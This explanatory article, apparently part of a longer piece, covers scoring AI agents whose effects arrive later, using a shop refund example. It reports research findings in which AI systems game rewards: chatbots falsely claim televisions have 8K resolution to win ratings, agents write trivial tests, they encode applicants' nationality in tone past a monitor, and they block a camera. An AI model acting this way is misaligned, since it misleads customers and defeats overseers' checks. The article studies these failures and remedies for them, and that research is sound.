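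Two futures can also differ by chance. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. If a simulator draws that event separately for each future, the vase will break in exactly one of them in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of comparisons, even when the agent has done nothing. Using the same random numbers in both futures removes this difference, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

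A measure of change doesn't show whether the change is harmful, so someone has to decide which differences are side effects. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that has to minimise the mass of its waste. It might use a process that releases a small amount of toxic waste rather than one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste. In the shop, the largest difference between the two futures may be the refund, which the customer asked for.

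### Using the methods with real services

The reinforcement-learning experiments took place in small grid worlds, and several of them gave the agent a perfect model of its surroundings. They show that the choice of comparison matters, but they don't show how accurately anyone can predict a payment service, a mail provider and a customer. The three methods need different things from the services involved:

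| Method | What it needs | What it can show about the refund | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Access to the payment records on Thursday | Whether this refund arrived | Missing or expired records |
| Simulated clock | A stand-in for every service with delayed effects | Whether the agent's arrangements work in the cases tested | Stand-ins that behave better than the real services |
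| Paired rollouts | Copies of the world with and without the run, and a model of how each continues | Which later differences come from the run | A wrong model, or different luck in the two copies |

Waiting is the easiest method to apply. A simulated clock works well for the parts that the shop runs itself, such as its scheduler, email queue and database. The bank and the warehouse need stand-ins, and all the parts have to use the same clock. If the simulation reaches Thursday in ten seconds but the credential service still uses real time, a job with a one-hour credential succeeds in the test but fails on the real Thursday because the credential has expired.

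Full rollouts are the hardest to apply, because the shop can't copy a bank or a customer. But it can copy its own database and pending jobs at 10:04 and move the copy's clock forward. Comparing this with a second copy from just before 10:00, without the agent's run, could reveal that a scheduled job will email 4,000 customers instead of one. The shop has to block outgoing messages and payments from both copies, or the rollout will cause the effects it is meant to predict.

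In such a copy, a rollout and a simulated clock are nearly the same thing, since the tester lets time pass while the agent does nothing. The second copy adds information about cause. Comparing from the start is the natural choice for judging a finished run, because the tester wants to know about the broken vase and not only which step first put it at risk. This comparison gives the agent an incentive to undo its work if developers turn it into a reward, but not if the result is only a report for people to read.

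Waiting can also improve the simulations. If the stand-in for the bank accepts every transfer, every simulated refund arrives. Suppose a few months of Thursday inspections show that 1 transfer in 100 bounces. The tester could then force a rejection in one test and see whether the finance staff receive the new entry for a manual payment. This is quicker than making the stand-in reject transfers at the observed rate, which would take about 300 simulated refunds to have a 95% chance of producing even one rejection.

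## Should scores and training rewards wait for what people later do?

A tester can simulate a bank that rejects one transfer in a hundred, but can't tell from the shop's records whether this customer will post her coffee machine back. If the shop waited to see what she does, its score would cover the return as well as the request. But the score would then also reward the agent for influencing her, and researchers disagree about whether the extra information is worth that risk.

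### What a checker can require when a person decides

Suppose two customers receive the same email. One posts the machine back on Wednesday, and the other keeps it. As with the refund, the traces are identical, so nothing in them can distinguish the two cases. But unlike the payment service, which is bound by a contract, the customer has not promised to do anything. A rule that she must return the machine would also be wrong, because an agent could satisfy it by frightening her with an invented deadline.

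The checker can set requirements for the email instead:

| Sentence in the email | Verdict at 10:05 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We have paid your refund of 120 euros." | Fail | The payment is only due on Thursday |
| "Your refund of 120 euros should arrive by Thursday." | Pass | It matches the payment schedule |
| "Please post the machine within 30 days." | Pass, if the returns policy has that limit | The checker can look up the policy |
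| "You don't need to do anything else." | Fail | She still has to post the machine |

These verdicts enforce two requirements. Every factual claim must match the shop's records, and the email must disclose what remains undone, who has to do it and by when. The obligation ledger lists most of the open items, so a program can check the email's disclosures against it.

An email can pass both tests and still mislead, for example by leaving out that the customer pays the postage. The shop can add postage to the list of required disclosures, but only if someone thinks of it. Asking customers how satisfied they are seems to avoid that problem, because they can object to things that no rule mentions.

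### Why feedback on the spot rewards a rosy forecast

Developers often train language models on such judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this goes wrong when the value of an answer depends on later events:

1. Advice is useful or harmful because of what happens after the person acts on it.
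2. At the end of the conversation she has not acted yet, so her rating depends on what she expects.
3. What she expects depends on what the model has told her.
4. Training on her rating therefore rewards the model for raising her expectations, even if the advice makes her worse off.

In the formal model, a conversation ends at step k and the person's utility is the discounted sum of her rewards over the next N steps. The *foresight value* is the utility she expects, given her beliefs about the world. The *hindsight value* is the utility that a separate model of the world predicts. Both values use the same preferences and differ only in whether the prediction is based on her beliefs or on the separate model.

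The separate model can help even if it is inaccurate. If a developer keeps the conversation out of that model's prompt, the model's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating to it. The chatbot can still affect what the customer buys, but not whether the product works.

Liang and colleagues also bound the error from stopping too early. If rewards are counted only N steps ahead, the estimated difference between two ways of behaving is off by at most γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With daily rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible discounted total is 10, and the error is at most 4.3 when counting a week ahead and 0.38 when counting 30 days ahead.

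### Training on simulated outcomes

Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge. In the main experiment, the chatbot is a shopping assistant:

1. A language model plays a customer who needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of all three products on offer, but the customer has to ask.
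2. After the conversation, the customer buys one product or none.
3. The simulation reveals whether the purchase has the feature.
4. The simulated customer compares two such experiences and picks the better one, and these choices train the chatbot.

The comparison group skipped step 3. Llama-3.1-70B simulated both the customer and the outcomes. The chatbots were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each task, the team collected 10,000 comparisons for training and kept 1,200 scenarios for testing.

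They measured the customer's true utility separately from her rating. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,500 and she pays $1,850, the utility is 0.81.

The results for Llama-2-7B cover two training algorithms. PPO keeps generating new answers during training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

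| Algorithm | When the customer judged | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while true utility fell. In one example, the resulting chatbot said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did. A utility of 0.18 is only a little better than the 0 from buying nothing, but 0 is the best possible result in scenarios like this one.

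When the chatbot's own 7B model replaced the large simulator, true utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This supports the claim that a rough simulator is good enough, at least when the outcome is as simple as whether a product has a feature.

### The study with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and split them across ten of the shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with hindsight. Participants chose questions from a short menu, read answers the chatbot had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. Returning it counted as regret.

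| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The best evidence here for waiting is that the two chatbots' scores would have been equal if fixed at the end of the conversation, although one chatbot led to almost three times as much regret.

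The experiment is narrower than the question. The researchers assigned the requirements, and buyers learned the outcome during the study instead of living with a purchase for months. All the figures come from the team that proposed the method. The chatbot's false claims were already false when it made them, so a checker with access to the product table could have rejected them immediately, without any simulation. Hindsight adds more on questions that no such table can answer, such as whether a customer will find a machine too noisy.

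*PRISM-X* (2026), which studied personalised models with real and simulated users, found that flattery escalated only in conversations with real people, where each side became more sycophantic after the other did. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so at its next turn. Training on simulated users alone could therefore miss a problem that builds up with real ones.

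Two later methods apply hindsight to agents' tool calls. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) trains an agent with a teacher that is given the result of each action. *RELACE* (2026) compares how likely each action looks with and without knowledge of the run's final observation. Both methods learn only from data recorded during the run, so neither could use the fact that a refund fails after the run ends.

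### What happened to code after maintainers accepted it

Software projects provide real data on later outcomes. An agent or a person proposes a change as a pull request, and maintainers merge it if they approve. The merge resembles a passing score, and the public record shows what people then do with the code.

*Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects, 1,470 from agents and 1,332 from people. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, summarise its results and test how much they depend on the method. By the end of 2025, at least five months after each merge, developers had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines, counting each pull request equally. Within the same project, an unchanged agent line was about 17% less likely to be modified at any given moment than an unchanged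 human line (hazard ratio 0.83).

All of these pull requests had received the same "score" when they were merged, so that score could not predict which lines would last. But developers also change good code to add features, so a modified line isn't necessarily a mistake. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) therefore looked for and verified later pull requests that fixed a fault in the same file. Agents' pull requests were more likely than humans' to need such a fix within 30 days, with an odds ratio of 1.62. At that ratio, if 10% of human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of agents' would.

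Rahman and colleagues also describe studies by Xia and Miller, by Popescu and colleagues, and by Kraishan, which reached different conclusions:

| Study | Agent code compared with | Followed for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Will It Survive?* | Human code in the same 215 projects | At least 5 months | Agent lines last longer (hazard ratio 0.83) |
| *Who Finishes the Job?* | Human pull requests in the same 218 projects | 30 days | Agent pull requests need more fixes (odds ratio 1.62) |
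| Xia and Miller | Human lines in the same 182 projects | Up to a year | No significant difference overall (hazard ratio 1.11), but more fixes (1.49) |
| Popescu and colleagues | Human commits | Up to 3 weeks | Human commits more often keep all their lines |
| Kraishan | Human pull requests in the same projects | 90 days | Fewer follow-up changes for three agents, about the same for two |

None of these measures counts reverts separately, even though a revert, which undoes a change entirely, is often the clearest sign that maintainers regret accepting it.

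Some of the disagreement comes from the measurements. Rahman and colleagues analyzed the same data using 88 combinations of reasonable choices. Code by Devin, an agent that works without close supervision, was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects when lines were treated as independent, but in only 3 after accounting for lines in one project tending to change together. For agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost every combination showed longer survival.

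The results could also depend heavily on which files are counted. Including third-party and automatically generated files raised the unweighted share of human lines that were modified from 30.1% to 50.3%, because people's pull requests contained many more lines from such files. If a developer rewarded agents for code that survives, the choice of files could determine which agents earn the reward.

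The length of the wait matters too. In the first 14 days the hazard ratio for agent code was 1.01, so a two-week check would have found no difference. The outcome also depends on other people's work. Sawada and colleagues, whose results Rahman and colleagues also report, found that human developers did about 83% of the maintenance on files that agents had created. Code can survive because it is good, but also because nobody uses it or is willing to change it, so an agent rewarded for survival might learn to write code that people avoid.

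### Rewarding an outcome rewards influence over it

A news service that measures how well it predicts readers' clicks can improve its score by understanding its readers or by making them more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study when a learning system does the second. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a change is *hidden* if the system would not learn to act on it more often than chance, however long it trained, and *revealed* if it would.

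In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the present step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. An agent trained only on the present reward should learn to defect, and one with a simple learning algorithm did. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it represents any behavior that gives up reward now to change the world for a later gain, such as making readers easier to predict.

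Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. The selection step favoured agents whose earlier choices had improved their current position, even though the reward had not changed.

In a simulated news service, the same selection step made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. By design, recommendations in the simulation always changed readers to some extent, so the experiment shows that selection can speed up the change, not how large the change would be on a real service. Moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own investment, largely solved the problem in the small tests but did not work well in the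 news service.

The shop could create the same incentive without training on late outcomes. For example, it could run ten versions of the support agent and each month copy the ones with the fewest complaints. A version that makes the complaint form hard to find would then be more likely to be copied.

### Approval in place of observed outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training agents without rewarding them for what their actions lead to. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to the earlier actions that made them possible, so an agent can learn to set up a reward several steps ahead. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", counts only two rewards for each action:

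reward = immediate reward + approval

Approval is a supervisor's estimate of how much an action will help later, made without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn to make useful preparations if the supervisor understands why they are useful. It gains nothing from setting up a trick for a later step, but it can still gain by misleading the supervisor about the current one.

The team tested this in three settings:

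- **Writing tests.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then code, which it was graded on with its own tests. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA it earned less and its code was better.
- **Loan applications.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the new text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always gave the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality hardly ever objected. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions.
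- **A camera.** In a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. Ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

In all three settings, the two methods used the same rewards, and only the distance that rewards travelled back differed.

MONA's drawback is that its agents can't learn good strategies that nobody foresees. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which expert players thought was a blunder but which proved brilliant. A supervisor would probably not have approved it. The researchers consider MONA unnecessary for current systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as flattering a customer.

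Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on outcomes. A fixed copy of the model made a decision on each rewritten loan application, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to hide clues to the applicant's nationality in the tone, and the fixed copy responded to them. This is a problem for RLHS, because a simulated customer can also respond to hints. In their own comparison with RLHS, they accept hindsight as a proposed remedy for flattery, but argue that for future, superhuman systems it would be safer to use foresight and deal with flattery in other ways.

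A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), suggests that the supervisor is the difficult part. It starts from the original project's released data for a neural-network agent, which cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA. It then replaces the perfect supervisor with one that learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect supervisor. These trials ran for at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, so longer training might close much of the gap.

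### Time limits and true endings

A training run can stop because the task is over or because the developer has cut it off. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) show in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent learns different things about the time after the run in each case.

The paper's simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or jump to the second, which earns 1. In the second state it loses 1 at every step and can never leave. If the episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, because the losses would come after the episode ends.

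Many learning algorithms judge an action by its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. At a true ending, nothing follows, so only the reward counts. At a time limit, the algorithm should still add the value of the next state, a step known as bootstrapping. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1 at every step for ever is worth −1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −10, so the last-moment choice looks like this:

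| The cut-off counts as | Value of jumping | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| A true ending | 1 | 0 |
| A time limit | 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8 | 0 |

The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When the episode's end counted as a true ending and the robot was given the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end and fall over. With bootstrapping, a robot trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes making this distinction as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

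If the shop treats 10:05 as a true ending, a refund that bounces on Thursday doesn't affect the agent's reward. Treating 10:05 as a time limit would correct that, but the shop would then need to estimate the value of Monday's state. The robot can learn such values because its position at one cut-off also occurs in the middle of other episodes. Every support run, however, stops before its refund is due, so the runs alone contain no information about Thursday, and the estimate has to come from later records or somebody's judgement. MONA's approval serves the same purpose in the calculation as this estimate, but it comes from a supervisor's judgement instead of observed results.

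### Three ways to use later information

The shop could give each run a provisional score on Monday and revise it when the refund arrives or fails. If 99 in 100 refunds arrive, it might give 0.99 for the refund on Monday, then add 0.01 on Thursday if the refund arrived or subtract 0.99 if it failed. This lets developers compare agents early, provided that they label the scores as provisional. If the scores are used as training rewards, however, the agent has the same incentive to influence the final score as it would if the whole reward came on Thursday. If p is the provisional score and y the final one, the agent receives p + (y − p) = y in total.

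**Late outcomes for audit only.** The shop could train on Monday's verdicts and use later records to check them. If the checker passes 1,000 refunds and 40 of them bounce, the expected rate of 1 in 100 was too low, and staff can look for the cause. The audit gives the agent no direct reward for steering anyone. But if managers use the results to decide which versions of the agent to copy, they recreate the selection step in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. It is safer to use the audit to correct the checker than to rank the agents.

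**Approval based on foresight.** A supervisor could read the email on Monday and judge whether it will help the customer. RLHS is weaker evidence against this approach than it seems, because its shoppers knew only what the chatbot told them when they made the forecasts it learned to exploit. A supervisor who can see the product table and the payment schedule has facts that the agent can't change by writing a more cheerful email. Without independent facts, approval has the same weakness as a satisfaction rating.

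| | When training can use it | Effect of a refund that bounces | Reason to steer the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional score, revised later | Monday, with a correction on Thursday | Lowers this run's reward | As strong as with a late reward |
| Audit only | Monday | Leads staff to improve the checker | Weak, unless the shop selects agents by the results |
| Approval based on foresight | Monday | None, unless the supervisor foresaw it | None from her later actions, but the agent may try to mislead the supervisor |

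The shop can revise scores for some late effects and use others only for audits. Whether a refund arrives depends mostly on account details and the bank, and the agent's wording can hardly influence either, so revising that part of the score carries little risk. Whether the customer complains, returns the machine or buys another depends on what she believes, which the agent can influence because it writes to her directly. Those outcomes are better used for an audit. If the audit finds that many customers missed the deadline for posting their parcels, staff can add the deadline to the facts that every email must state, and the checker can enforce that rule at 10:05.
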